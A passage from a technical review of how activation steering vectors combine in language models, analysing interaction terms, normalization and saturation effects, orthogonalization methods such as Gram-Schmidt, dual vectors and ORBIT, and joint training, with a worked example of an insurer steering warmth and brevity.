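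The cosine similarity between a and b doesn't appear in the formula. Suppose an activation has two numbers, x and y, and f = 3x + y. Two copies of the vector (1, 0) have a cosine similarity of 1, yet each raises f by 3 and together they raise it by 6, so I is 0. Now let f = xy and start from (0, 0). The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) are orthogonal, and neither changes f alone, but together they raise it to 1. This product is a crude model of a feature that later layers compute only when both inputs are present.

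Overlap can therefore spoil a combination without any interaction. In the earlier example with a cosine of −0.45, the expert vector reduces the push towards brevity by 1.8 whether or not the brevity vector is active. The insurer could see that loss by testing the expert vector alone, whereas interaction appears only when both vectors are active.

### Normalization and saturation

The effects of steering vectors don't add linearly even when the vectors are orthogonal. One reason is normalization, which rescales the residual stream before each layer processes it. Suppose the activation has length 10 and a layer rescales it to length 1. Adding a steering vector of length 10 at right angles to the activation gives a vector of length √200, so after rescaling the component along the steering vector is 10/√200 = 0.71. Adding a second steering vector of length 10, at right angles to both, increases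 the length to √300 and reduces the component along each steering vector to 10/√300 = 0.58. Each steering vector therefore has 18% less effect than it would alone.

Small pushes hardly interact in this way. If both pushes have length 1 instead of 10, the component falls only from 0.0995 to 0.0990, or half a percent. In this example aᵀHb is exactly 0, so the small-step formula gives no interaction. A test with small coefficients may therefore reveal little about how the vectors interact at the larger ones a developer ends up using.

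Saturation is the other feature. A probability can't exceed 100%, so an attribute that is already likely has little room to become likelier. Suppose two vectors each add 2 to the log-odds of a warm answer, and their effects on the log-odds add exactly. The percentages depend on where the model starts:

| Unsteered | One vector | Both vectors | I in percentage points | I in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
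| 50% | 88% | 98% | −28 | 0 |
| 12% | 50% | 88% | 0 | 0 |
| 2% | 12% | 50% | +28 | 0 |

The same two vectors seem to weaken each other's effects in the top row and strengthen them in the bottom row. Tests of additivity should therefore use log-odds where possible. Some researchers already measure the effects of single vectors this way. For example, *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) defines a vector's effect as the slope of a logit difference against the coefficient.

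A judge's score from 0 to 100 is also bounded, but it has no underlying logit. Pharmacologists have the same problem with drug effects. *Predicting Unseen Scientific Interactions* (2026) describes their usual solution, Bliss independence, which gives a combined effect of E₁ + E₂ − E₁E₂ for two drugs that act independently. Two drugs that each block 60% of a process should block 84% together, since the second acts on the 40% that the first leaves. For steering scores near either end of a scale, this is a more sensible expectation than addition.

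### Vectors for combined attributes

The idea that meanings can be added and subtracted as vectors is older than steering. In 2013, a small network called Word2Vec learned a vector for each word by predicting words from their neighbors. In the best-known example, the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". Braun credits such word vectors with showing that vector arithmetic on meanings could work. But Word2Vec gives a word the same vector in every sentence, and an analogy test only checks which word lies nearest to the result, whereas a sum of steering vectors added to a residual stream still has to pass through many layers.

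Todd and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, brought the idea inside a transformer. A function vector makes a model perform a task, such as naming a country's capital, without any examples in the prompt. Todd and colleagues extracted these vectors from the model GPT-J while it was working through prompts that did contain examples. They then built a vector for a task on the last item of a list out of three others:

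last item's capital = last item + first item's capital − first item

Given the list "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France", the three individual vectors should produce France (the last country), Rome (the capital of the first country) and Italy (the first country). Their combination should produce Paris, the capital of the last country. The combination's accuracy was compared with that of a vector extracted directly for the combined task, and with that of the unsteered model given ten examples.

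| Task on the last item | Ten examples | Extracted vector | Combined vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitalize its first letter | 75% | 76% | 95% |
| Capitalize it | 91% | 64% | 76% |
| Name the country's capital | 32% | 15% | 60% |
| Name the product's maker | 35% | 30% | 41% |
| Put the verb in the past tense | 89% | 18% | 29% |
| Make it plural | 90% | 28% | 29% |
| Give its antonym | 25% | 2% | 7% |
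| Translate it into French | 45% | 16% | 6% |

The combination did better than prompting with ten examples on three tasks. It mostly failed on the last four, including two that the model does very well from examples. Todd and colleagues suggest that addition works because picking a word from a list and transforming it use complementary mechanisms. If so, two attributes that both shape every word of a reply, such as warmth and brevity, may be harder to combine.

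The successes also count against the claim that the combined vector exactly equals the one extracted for the combined task. If the two were equal, they would have the same accuracy, but on capitals the combined vector scored 60% and the extracted one 15%.

Zai and colleagues measured this gap directly for pairs of Jungian thinking styles by comparing each pair's joint vector with the best weighted sum of the two single-style vectors. On Llama, the difference averaged 0.38 of the joint vector's length, so the sum accounted for roughly 85% of the joint vector's squared length. Sums of two vectors for unrelated styles accounted for about 40%, because all the style vectors have something in common. Qwen gave similar results. On Gemma, the average difference was only 0.19, but the difference for unrelated styles was just 0.38, and in half of the pairs one of the two weights was 0.15 or less.

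The misses varied widely between pairs. Introverted intuition with extroverted thinking came closest to a sum in all three models, with misses between 0.05 and 0.24. Introverted sensing with extroverted intuition was always the worst, with misses between 0.60 and 0.68. The fitted weights were also often far from equal. For introverted thinking with extroverted intuition on Llama, they were 0.93 and 0.25, so plain addition, which weights both the same, would have missed by more. The weights may be unequal because Zai and colleagues ranked characters by the sum of two scores, and whichever score varies more among the characters has more influence on that ranking.

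A mismatch between a joint vector and its fitted sum doesn't prove that the two styles interact. The ten characters with the highest combined score may also score high on a third style, and the joint vector would then contain that style even if activations were perfectly linear in all eight styles. Zai and colleagues also didn't steer with the fitted sums. One of their joint vectors moved both of its scores on Llama, but the closest sum might have done the same.

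It may not matter much whether the two vectors are equal, because an attribute doesn't have a single correct vector. For each of 36 behaviors, Braun built vectors from seven types of prompt. The vectors for the same behavior pointed in clearly different directions but worked about equally well.

*I found >800 orthogonal "write code" steering vectors*, a post from the summer 2024 MATS research program, starts with a vector that made a small Qwen model answer in computer code when added at layer 8. New vectors were then trained to produce the same activations at layer 16 while being orthogonal to the original and to one another. More than 800 of them made the model write code.

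The post also gives clear evidence against linearity. If the layers between 8 and 16 were linear, the average of several such vectors would produce the same layer-16 activations as each one alone, and the model would write code. Instead, the average of the first two vectors produced code only some of the time, the average of three produced an ordinary prose answer, and the average of twenty produced a refusal with no code.

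The average probably had no coding effect because it was too short. An average of twenty orthogonal vectors of equal length is only 22% as long as each of them. The original vector had length 7, and the new ones were much longer. When the author shortened some of the new vectors to 7, they had no coding effect either. This looks like a threshold below which a vector does almost nothing, which is incompatible with linear effects. The author suspects that either the model stores common features in many redundant directions or the vectors are inputs unlike anything in normal use, but finds neither explanation fully convincing.

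### Adding personality vectors

*PERSONA* (Feng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest case that the effects of steering on behavior add up linearly. The team built ten mean-difference vectors for a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, one for each end of each Big Five trait, such as "outgoing" and "solitary" for extraversion. GPT-4.1-mini scored how strongly replies showed a trait, from 0 to 100. On a separate 1-to-5 scale, its ratings of 200 replies had an average correlation of 0.91 with those of three human experts.

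In an adapted personality questionnaire, adding the outgoing and compassionate vectors raised both extraversion and agreeableness. Subtracting the compassionate vector instead kept extraversion high and lowered agreeableness. These results show that the scores moved in the expected directions, but not that the amounts added up. Another experiment does test the amounts, because it includes all four runs:

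| Vectors applied | Inventive | Nervous | Careless |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3 | 13.0 | 2.8 |
| Inventive | 88.4 | 12.8 | 3.5 |
| Nervous | 63.1 | 45.6 | 10.5 |
| Both | 87.9 | 44.8 | 11.2 |
| Interaction term | −0.3 | −0.6 | 0.0 |

The interaction terms are close to zero. Feng and colleagues point out that even the unintended rise in carelessness is the sum of the two vectors' separate effects. They conclude that vectors that aren't quite orthogonal still have predictable joint effects.

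But this pair was an easy test, because the inventive vector barely changes nervousness and the nervous vector barely changes inventiveness. Feng and colleagues chose the inventive vector because it has little overlap with the other two traits. Other pairs in their set overlap heavily, with a cosine of 0.75 between calm and dependable and −0.71 between calm and careless. These values are far from the approximate orthogonality they claim. They report this kind of test for only one pair, at one coefficient.

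The scores for single vectors suggest that the effects of overlapping pairs would be further from adding linearly. A vector overlaps completely with itself, so doubling its coefficient is the same as adding a second copy. The first copy of the nervous vector raised nervousness by 32.6 points, from 13.0 to 45.6, and the second raised it by another 51.2. For carelessness, the first copy added 81.0 points and the second only 12.4. The interaction between the two copies, which is the second gain minus the first, is therefore +18.6 points for nervousness and −68.6 for carelessness. Neither interaction is close to zero when the scores are converted to log-odds.

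A further experiment held the outgoing vector at a coefficient of 1 and varied the compassionate one. Extraversion changed by at most 1.2 points, which Feng and colleagues take as evidence that the two vectors are causally independent. But all of these runs included the outgoing vector, so they can't show what it does to the compassionate vector's effect. The single-vector scores supply the missing runs:

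| Compassionate coefficient | Change in agreeableness, alone | Change with outgoing at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | −19.0 | −5.7 |
| +1 | +5.1 | +5.2 |
| +2 | +6.3 | +7.4 |

Steering toward compassion has the same effect with or without the outgoing vector. Steering away from it has 70% less effect when the outgoing vector is active. This interaction is 13.3 points, and the margins of error are between 1 and 2 points. The reduction is still 59% when measured in log-odds, so saturation doesn't explain it. With the outgoing vector active, compassion dropped by nearly the same small amount at five neighboring layers. Unless the two sets of scores come from different questions or settings, the two vectors' effects don't add linearly when compassion is lowered, which is the direction with the most room for change.

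Many such tests are uninformative because the scores start near their maximum. The unsteered model already scores 93.5 for dependability and 96.1 for calm, so raising both can't show whether their effects add. Zai and colleagues had the same difficulty in their three models, where steering lowered some style scores by more than 40 points out of 100 but raised none by more than 10.8. Tests of additivity should include negative coefficients for such attributes.

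### Orthogonal directions that affect each other

Adding or removing a direction doesn't change how strongly an orthogonal direction is present at that layer, but it may do so in subsequent layers. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) took a mean-difference direction for refusing requests and trained a second refusal direction orthogonal to it. When they removed either direction from the activations, the other became weaker in the later layers.

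They therefore propose a stricter standard, representational independence. Two directions meet this standard if removing either one from the activations doesn't change the activations' cosine similarity with the other in any layer considered. They added this condition to the training and found several refusal directions that nearly met it. Removing several of these together had a larger effect than removing one, but each additional direction added less.

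Representational independence rules out side effects between two directions, but not interactions. If removing one direction always weakened the other by the same fixed amount, the two would not be representationally independent, but their effects would still be additive. The experiment still shows why we can't determine what happens downstream from near-zero cosines, such as those Kang and colleagues found between language, brevity and refusal vectors.

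The curvature of f matters more for interactions than the angle between the vectors. Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, estimated the matrix H for three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on four behaviors and at three layers each. The curvature was between 50 and 3,727 times as strong along the most curved direction as along the least curved one they estimated.

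With e₁, e₂ and so on for the directions of curvature and λ₁, λ₂ and so on for its strength along each, the interaction is

aᵀHb = Σ λᵢ(a · eᵢ)(b · eᵢ)

Two vectors interact strongly if both have even a small component along the same highly curved direction, and orthogonal vectors can share such a component. Suppose a and b have length 1 and each has 2% of its squared length along a direction with a curvature of 1,000, while the curvature everywhere else is 1. That one direction contributes 1,000 × 0.02 = 20 to the interaction, and all the others together contribute less than 1. Azizi and colleagues found that mean-difference vectors typically have 1 to 5% of their squared length in the 15 most curved directions combined.

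However, they don't report aᵀHb for any pair of vectors. Their f is also the negative log probability of a token rather than a logit. It is curved even if every logit responds linearly, and according to their analysis, the part of H that includes this curvature usually dominates. Their results therefore give reason to doubt that effects on token probabilities add up, but they are weaker evidence about whether effects on logits do.

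*Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) suggests a different explanation for thresholds. It maps how a model responds to activations in a plane spanned by two orthogonalized language vectors, one from English to Chinese and one from English to Greek, and finds a separate basin for each language. If later layers correct small deviations within a basin, a weak push towards Chinese would mostly disappear, while a stronger one would carry the activation into the Chinese basin. Two pushes towards the same language that do nothing separately might then succeed together. This reasoning doesn't extend to pushing towards Chinese and Greek at once, since a reply can't be entirely in both.

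### The few direct measurements

Researchers have rarely measured the interaction term for steering vectors. Many studies report how a combination performs but omit some of the four runs needed to calculate the interaction, or report them only as averages over several attributes. The results of Feng and colleagues allow the calculation, as does a test by Ogasawara and colleagues, who subtracted a flattery vector and added a warmth vector, separately and together. In the latter test, the interaction for flattering answers is +6 percentage points, or +0.26 in log-odds, compared with an effect of −1.9 in log-odds from subtracting the flattery vector alone. For warm answers, the interaction is −1 point, or −0.02 in log-odds. If the test had about 200 questions, 6 points is only 12 questions, so both interactions may be noise.

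Combining attributes in a prompt provides more detailed evidence, although the mechanism may differ from steering. Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, gave five models conversations with hints about the user's race, gender or age, then asked for five movie recommendations. When a conversation contained two kinds of hint, the change in activations was close to a combination of the changes from each hint alone, but the recommendations shifted 28 to 38% less than the sum of the two separate shifts.

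The vector claim seems to hold roughly here. The behavior claim appears to fail, but the measure makes that failure doubtful. Yan and colleagues used the distance between the plot summaries of the recommended movies, and a distance has no sign. Rewording a conversation may change a few titles regardless of the hints. Adding the two separate distances counts that background change twice, while the joint distance counts it once. If the distances consisted only of background change, the joint distance would be 50% below the sum.

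*LLM GerryMandering* (2026) proves a related point about audits that compare groups of people, which can appear to find an interaction even when the effects add exactly. Suppose one characteristic shifts a model's answers by 3 and another shifts them by 4 in an orthogonal direction. If the shifts add exactly, the joint shift has length 5. An auditor would find amplification by comparing this with the larger shift, since 5 is more than 4, but compression by comparing it with the sum of the two lengths, since 5 is less than 7.

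Yan and colleagues also calculated a signed measure with the same form as the interaction term. On a Llama model, hints that the user was Black rather than White raised the share of racially stereotyped movies by 26 percentage points when other hints suggested a woman, but by only 10 when they suggested a man. Such interactions were rare and differed between models. Only 12 remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

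The effects of asking for attributes in words don't add up linearly either. *PRISM* (2026) instructed models that act as judges to give more or less weight to two properties at once, for all 15 pairs of six properties. The typical interaction between two instructions was about a third as large as the typical effect of a single instruction.

### A test for one pair

The insurer could test whether the effects of its brevity and warmth vectors add with an experiment of moderate size. It would first choose a signed measure for each attribute. For brevity, the logarithm of the reply's length is better than the length itself. If each vector alone halves a reply's length, independent effects should together reduce it to a quarter, and these changes add on a logarithmic scale. For warmth, the insurer could use the log-odds that a reader calls a reply warm.

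The insurer would then test five coefficients for each vector (two negative, zero and two positive), running all 25 combinations on the same prompts. Four runs are enough to calculate one interaction term, but the full grid shows whether that term grows with steering strength, as it does under normalization. The grid also includes each vector alone at several strengths, so the insurer can distinguish saturation of a single vector from an interaction between the two.

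The insurer should measure both the average interaction and how much it varies between prompts. Braun found that the effect of a single vector varies widely between inputs and can even reverse. An interaction of +1 on half of the prompts and −1 on the other half would average zero, but the combination would still be unpredictable for every customer. If the interaction has a standard deviation of 1 between prompts, 400 prompts are enough to estimate its average to within about 0.1. Before running the test, the insurer should also decide how large an interaction would matter, for instance a fifth of the weaker vector's own effect.

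A cheaper calculation can predict the result for small coefficients. With f as a logit difference and g(h) for its slope at h,

aᵀHb ≈ a · [g(h + δb) − g(h − δb)] / 2δ

for a small number δ. This takes two slope calculations per prompt and no generated text. Comparing it with the grid would show up to what strength the small-step approximation holds.

If the interaction stays near zero across the grid, the insurer can predict any combination from the single-vector runs, and any remaining problems come from overlap or weak vectors. If the interaction is large, the random-vector control can again show whether the size of the push causes it, in which case smaller coefficients should help. Otherwise, the model responds to warmth and brevity together in a way that the single-vector runs don't predict, and the insurer will have to tune or train the two vectors as a pair.

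## Making directions orthogonal before combining them

A developer who knows that two steering vectors overlap can change them before adding them, so that pushing along one no longer pushes along the other. Ogasawara and colleagues made two vectors in Llama 2, one for seeking power (p) and one for "coordination" (q), meaning a willingness to cooperate with other AI systems. The two overlap heavily, with a cosine similarity of 0.87. If both are scaled to length 1, adding q moves an activation by 1 along q and by 0.87 along p.

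### Three ways to orthogonalize a pair

Gram-Schmidt orthogonalization keeps one vector as it is and subtracts the shared part from the other. If the developer keeps p, the new coordination vector is

q' = q − 0.87p

Adding q' doesn't change the activation's position along p. But the length of q' is √(1 − 0.87²) = 0.49, about half that of q. Scaling q' back to length 1 doesn't restore the original direction. Its cosine with the original coordination vector q is still only 0.49, so it is less similar to q than the power vector p is, at 0.87.

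The result also depends on the order. If the developer keeps q instead, the power vector loses half its length. Keeping p unchanged stops the adjusted q from moving the activation along p, but adding p still moves it by 0.87 along the original q. The vector for the attribute that most needs protection should therefore come first. With more vectors, the last one loses the most length. If four vectors all have a cosine of 0.87 with one another, the last keeps 41% of its length.

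Symmetric orthogonalization changes both vectors equally. It turns p and q away from each other by about 30 degrees each, until they are at right angles. This gives the orthogonal pair closest to the originals. Bhandari and colleagues used the same idea on the Big Five traits. The order of the vectors doesn't matter, but neither attribute keeps its original direction. Each new vector has a cosine of 0.86 with its own original and 0.50 with the other original.

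The dual vector for q is the shortest vector that moves an activation by 1 along q and by 0 along p:

w = (q − 0.87p) / (1 − 0.87²)

It points the same way as the Gram-Schmidt vector but has a length of 2.03. The table compares what the developer adds for coordination under each procedure.

| Vector added for coordination | Push along q | Push along p | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 0.87 | 1 |
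| Gram-Schmidt | 0.24 | 0 | 0.49 |
| Gram-Schmidt, scaled to length 1 | 0.49 | 0 | 1 |
| Symmetric | 0.86 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Dual | 1 | 0 | 2.03 |

The dual procedure amounts to plain addition with recalculated coefficients, since w = 4.11q − 3.58p. The length of the total push depends on which changes the developer wants. Raising both attributes by 1 takes a push of length 1.03. Raising one by 1 and lowering the other by 1 takes a push of length 3.9, because the two vectors differ so little that the developer has to amplify the difference. If the insurer's warmth and flattery vectors overlapped this much, adding warmth without flattery would take a longer push than adding both.

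With less overlap, the choice of procedure hardly matters. At a cosine of 0.3, Gram-Schmidt keeps 95% of the second vector's length, and the dual vector is only 5% longer than the original.

### Setting a position instead of pushing

Ogasawara and colleagues change three things about plain addition. First, they find each vector's useful range by varying its coefficient and recording how strongly the model prefers answers that show the attribute. They pick the range around zero where this score rises steeply from near its lowest value to near its highest. For the power vector, this range runs from about −0.6 to 0.5. They relabel its ends −1 and 1, so that a coefficient of 1 means the useful maximum for every attribute.

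On TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answering, Llama 3.1 8B selected the truthful answer on 63% of questions without steering. Plain addition lowered this to 43.5% without clipping, but only to 54% with clipping.

Their second change, "parameterized" steering, sets the activation's position along a vector instead of pushing it by a fixed amount:

h' = h + (t − u · h)u

Here u is the steering vector scaled to length 1, and t is the target position. Before clipping, a coefficient of 1 stands for the average position of examples with the attribute, and −1 for the average position of examples without it. An activation already near the target changes only slightly.

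When two steering vectors overlap, setting an activation's position along the second changes its position along the first. Suppose an activation starts at 0 along both p and q. Setting its position along p to 1 also moves it to 0.87 along q. Setting its position along q to −1 then takes a push of −1.87 along q, which moves it from 1 to −0.63 along p, so the developer who asked for more power-seeking gets less. In effect, the first attribute is steered by p − 0.87q, the vector that Gram-Schmidt would have produced.

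The third change, a coordinate map, removes this dependence on order. It writes the activation as

h = r + ap + bq

where r is orthogonal to both vectors, and a and b are the new coordinates. If the activation is exactly p, its ordinary position along q is 0.87, but its coordinate b is 0. Setting a leaves b alone, so the developer can set them in either order. In these coordinates p and q become (1, 0) and (0, 1), which is why Ogasawara and colleagues call the step orthogonalization.

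But raising b by 1 still adds the original q, which moves the activation by 0.87 along p. The map changes how the method measures the activation but not the direction the method adds.

### Where the gain comes from

Ogasawara and colleagues tested ten pairs of attributes with cosines between 0.62 and 0.87 on Llama 2. Sensitivity is how much one attribute's logit score varies with the other attribute's coefficient, and range is how far the attribute's own coefficient can move that score.

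| Method | Sensitivity | Range, other attribute at −1 | Range, other attribute at +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain addition | 1.508 | 1.550 | 1.794 |
| Setting positions one after the other | 0.975 (set first) or 0.355 (set second) | 3.221 | 3.040 |
| Setting positions in the new coordinates | 0.827 | 3.221 | 3.511 |

Most of the improvement appears without the coordinate map. Setting positions one after the other, without the map, doubles the range. Its sensitivity averages 0.665 over the two orders, which is lower than with the map. It also scored higher than with the map on the truthfulness test (84 against 78.5) and on tests for toxicity and bias.

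The same holds for myopia and wealth-seeking. Their directions have a cosine of 0.03, so orthogonalizing them changes almost nothing, yet the full method cut the sensitivity of the wealth-seeking score by 61%, from 0.571 to 0.223. The drop for the overlapping pairs was 45%.

Some of the drop may come from smaller shifts in the activation. In the unclipped formulas, moving a coefficient from −1 to 1 shifts the activation by twice the distance between the two averages under plain addition, but by only that distance when setting positions. If the clipped versions keep this ratio, setting positions moves the second attribute less. Smaller shifts could also explain the larger ranges, because plain addition of two overlapping vectors can overshoot the point where the score peaks. Myopia, which had little overlap to cause overshooting, had a smaller range under the full method (1.3 instead of 2.0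 with wealth-seeking at −1).

Free text gives a different picture. When GPT-5-mini rated whole replies from 0 to 10, the average ranges over six pairings were:

| Method | Other attribute at −1 | Other attribute at +1 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain addition | 1.95 | 2.79 |
| Setting positions one after the other | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Setting positions in the new coordinates | 2.24 | 3.29 |

Here the map is essential to the method of setting positions, but the full method beats plain addition by only 0.3 and 0.5 points. The 0.3 comes entirely from one pairing, and plain addition would be slightly ahead without that pairing. On Qwen3 8B, again scored by logits, the full method had a larger average range than plain addition when the other attribute was at −1 (0.69 against 0.54) but a smaller one when it was at +1 (0.38 against 0.62).

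The insurer's own pair, warmth with less flattery, improved only partly. The first two rows repeat the percentages given earlier.

| Method | Flattering answers | Warm answers |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 85.0 | 61.5 |
| Plain addition | 51.5 | 30.0 |
| Adding in the new coordinates | 51.5 | 42.0 |
| Setting positions in the new coordinates | 51.5 | 43.0 |

In the third row, warmth should have stayed at 30.0, because adding in the new coordinates is the same as plain addition if the strengths are the same. Either the strengths differed or the code does something that isn't in the paper's formulas.

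Warmth also stayed well below its unsteered level, although Ogasawara and colleagues had tried to keep flattery out of the warmth examples. They had AI models write five answers to each of 1,000 prompts, from very cold to very warm, with the same facts, recommendations and degree of agreement. In 503 cases the answer had to contradict the user, and an AI reviewer found that none of the answers gave in, whatever their warmth. The remaining link between warmth and flattery therefore probably doesn't come from flattery in the warm examples. But the flattery vector comes from a separate, older dataset and may itself contain warmth.

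The warmth vector probably also encodes length. The very warm answers were longer than the very cold ones for 79.5% of prompts, so steering with this vector may lengthen answers that the insurer wants to keep short.

### ORBIT's rotation

Ghasemi and colleagues designed ORBIT to handle both unequal lengths and overlap. In Llama-3.2-3B, the length ratio between their longest and shortest trait vectors was 2.8 at layer 7, but only 1.4 and 1.6 at layers 14 and 21. The trait with the longest vector also changed with depth. Some vectors overlapped, such as the pairs of tone vectors in the earlier examples, which had cosines of −0.45 and 0.46.

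ORBIT needs no training. It builds a shared subspace once for each set of attributes, then repeats the other three steps for every token the model generates:

1. **Joint subspace.** Each attribute contributes two directions, its mean-difference vector and the main remaining direction in which its example pairs vary. Together, the directions for K attributes span a subspace of at most 2K dimensions. ORBIT leaves everything outside it unchanged.
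2. **Gate.** For each attribute, with b for its mean-difference vector at length 1, the gate is g = max(0, −h · b). It is zero if the activation already points towards the attribute, and it grows as the activation points further away.
3. **Combined target.** ORBIT adds up the vectors, each multiplied by its gate, and scales the sum to length 1. This is the target direction t.
4. **Rotation.** ORBIT turns the part of the activation inside the subspace until it points along t, keeping its length.

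If h_in is the part inside the subspace and h_out the rest, the result is

h' = h_out + ‖h_in‖t

An optional boost then adds each attribute's mean-difference vector, multiplied by its gate and a shared coefficient. Ghasemi and colleagues can apply all of this twice in every layer because rotation, unlike repeated addition, doesn't lengthen the activation.

Unlike Deng's GEMS, ORBIT doesn't make the attribute directions orthogonal to one another, despite the word "orthogonal" in its full name. Its target is a sum of the original, overlapping vectors. For example, the directions for the concise and expert tones have a cosine of −0.45. If an activation is at 2 along concise and −1 along expert, with nothing else in the subspace, only the expert gate opens. According to the paper's pseudocode, the activation's entire component in the subspace then rotates towards expert. This puts it at 2.0 along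 expert and −0.9 along concise, so it is no longer concise. The concise gate may open instead at the next intervention, so steering could alternate between the two attributes.

Even so, ORBIT did better than plain addition in Ghasemi and colleagues' tests. They also compared it with K-Steering, which trains a small classifier to recognize the attributes and pushes activations in the direction that raises the classifier's scores. These are the geometric gains, averaged here over three models:

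| Attributes steered | Plain addition | K-Steering | ORBIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tone | 2.79 | 0.59 | 3.00 |
| Two tones | 0.63 | −0.05 | 1.05 |
| Three tones | −0.07 | −0.36 | 0.28 |
| One personality trait | 2.32 | 1.27 | 3.34 |
| Two personality traits | 0.57 | −0.06 | 1.76 |
| Three personality traits | 0.39 | 0.00 | 0.94 |

ORBIT leads in every row, but its gain also shrinks as the number of attributes rises, and it scored lower in a later comparison. Ghasemi and colleagues also used ORBIT to raise one tone while lowering another. In Llama-3.2-3B, the casual-tone score rose from 1.5 to 8.2 and the expert-tone score fell from 7.3 to 1.4. This is easier than increasing warmth without increasing flattery, because casual writing tends to sound less expert anyway.

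Rotation accounts for less than half of the gain in trait scores. For pairs of traits on Qwen-2.5-7B, the average score was about 1.7 without steering, 2.4 with rotation alone and 3.5 with the boost added at its normal strength. The boost adds the original vectors only where the activation points the wrong way. Doubling it raised the score to 4.1, but coherence fell from 82 to 57 out of 100.

Ghasemi and colleagues tested the joint subspace by comparing ORBIT with simpler ways of combining one rotation per attribute. For empathy and sycophancy, the best simple combination raised sycophancy only from 1.94 to 2.00, while ORBIT raised it to 3.44. For the opposed pair, concise and expert tones, the average score was 6.63 without steering, 6.91 with the best simple combination and 7.03 with ORBIT. All the scores fall on sixteenths of a point, which suggests 16 replies per method, so ORBIT's lead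 on the two tones may well be due to chance. The simple combinations had no boost, so if ORBIT had one in these tests, part of its lead on empathy and sycophancy comes from that.

### Which inner product defines "orthogonal"

All of these methods measure angles with the ordinary dot product, but training gives no reason to prefer it. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, show this for the last step of a language model, where each token's logit is the dot product λ · γ of the final activation λ and the token's vector γ. Multiplying every γ by an invertible matrix A, and every λ by the inverse of A's transpose, leaves all the logits unchanged but can change the angles between the token vectors. Two models could therefore behave identically but have different cosines for the same pair of attributes.

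Park and colleagues propose to fix the angles by meaning. They call two concepts causally separable if each can vary freely while the other stays the same. Language and gender are separable, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" all exist. A change from English to French and a change from English to Russian are not, because a word can't undergo both. A causal inner product is one under which separable concepts are orthogonal. The version they use is

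⟨x, y⟩ = xᵀC⁻¹y

where C is the covariance matrix of the token vectors. It rests on the assumption that for a word picked at random from the vocabulary, its value on one concept tells us almost nothing about its value on a separable one. Even then, a whole family of inner products qualifies, and they choose the simplest without a principle that singles it out.

The choice of inner product can make a large difference. Suppose p and q were directions in the token vectors' space, and the token vectors varied independently along p + q and p − q. If their variance were about 14 times as large along p + q as along p − q, then p and q would be orthogonal under the causal inner product, despite their ordinary cosine of 0.87, and Gram-Schmidt would have nothing to remove.

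In the theory, the direction used to measure a concept in the model is generally not the one to add to change it. To change one concept without disturbing a separable one, a steering vector has to be orthogonal to the other concept's measuring direction, not to its steering vector. A steering vector that meets this condition is a dual vector. The dual vectors for p and q have a cosine of −0.87 with each other, so two steering vectors can be far from orthogonal without interfering.

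In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, Yao, Li and Liu (2026) make a similar distinction for activations in general. Subtracting one average from another requires no inner product, but calculating a cosine does. They show that, for the query and key vectors inside an attention block, the model's behavior doesn't determine the ordinary cosine, because these vectors can be transformed without changing the model's output. The same transformation doesn't affect the residual stream, so this argument doesn't rule out using cosines there.

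It is unclear how much of this applies to steering in practice, because Park and colleagues' results concern the final activation, while most steering happens in middle layers, where many nonlinear computations follow. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) treats causal orthogonality as an ideal case in which steering would have no side effects.

In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues find similar results with random data and argue that such orthogonality is trivially true in high-dimensional spaces. If they are right, a cosine near zero under the causal inner product is weak evidence that two attributes are separable.

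### Whether the shared part belongs to the attribute

The main objection to orthogonalization is that part of a vector's steering effect may come from its overlap with the other vector. Gram-Schmidt removes this shared component from one of the two vectors. The dual vector is longer, but it also lacks the shared component.

Kuli's anger vector and the trait vectors in *Activation-Space Personality Steering* steered less well without their shared content, which supports the objection. Bhandari and colleagues saw hardly any loss of strength, but they used symmetric orthogonalization, which changes each vector less. When two vectors have a cosine of 0.68, as openness and extraversion do, each new vector still has a cosine of 0.93 with its original.

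The free-text results of Ogasawara and colleagues also fit the objection. Setting positions in the new coordinates worked, and this method adds the original vectors, including the part they share. When the positions were set one after the other, which removes the shared part from the attribute set first, the ratings barely moved. If the attribute being rated was the one set first, the loss is larger than a shorter vector would explain. Power-seeking and wealth-seeking have a cosine of 0.73, so 68% of the vector's length remains, but the range fell by more than 75% in every test.

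Noise could also weaken an orthogonalized vector, because every mean-difference vector contains some random error from its examples. Subtracting p from q removes most of the content but leaves the error, so an error of 10% of the vector's length becomes at least 20% of what remains. The developer can tell the two causes apart by rebuilding both vectors from several times as many examples. If noise was the problem, the orthogonalized vector should steer better. If it still fails, the attribute probably needed the part it shared with the other attribute.

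## Learning the directions together

Orthogonalization changes steering vectors after the developer has made them, with no test of whether the part removed mattered. Joint training fits several directions at once, so that each one is adjusted for the effects of the others.

Suppose an activation has three numbers, one for a casual tone, one for empathy and one for short sentences. Plain replies average (0, 0, 0), casual replies (1, 0, 1), empathetic replies (0, 1, 1), and replies that are both casual and empathetic (1, 1, 1). The two mean-difference vectors add up to (1, 1, 2), which overshoots the third number by 1. If the developer instead fits both vectors to all three kinds of steered reply by least squares, each vector adds 2/3 to the third number. Together they overshoot by only 1/3, but each one alone falls short by 1/3. No two fixed vectors can fit all three cases exactly, but a push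 that depends on the current activation can, because it can stop adding to the third number once that number reaches 1.

The price is labelled examples for every attribute, and usually another round of training whenever the developer adds an attribute.

### The four terms of MAT-Steer

Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2025) introduced MAT-Steer in *Multi-Attribute Steering of Language Models via Targeted Intervention*. They illustrate the problem with the question "How has immigration harmed the job market?" A model steered only towards helpfulness may accept the premise that immigration harmed it, while one steered only against bias may refuse to answer.

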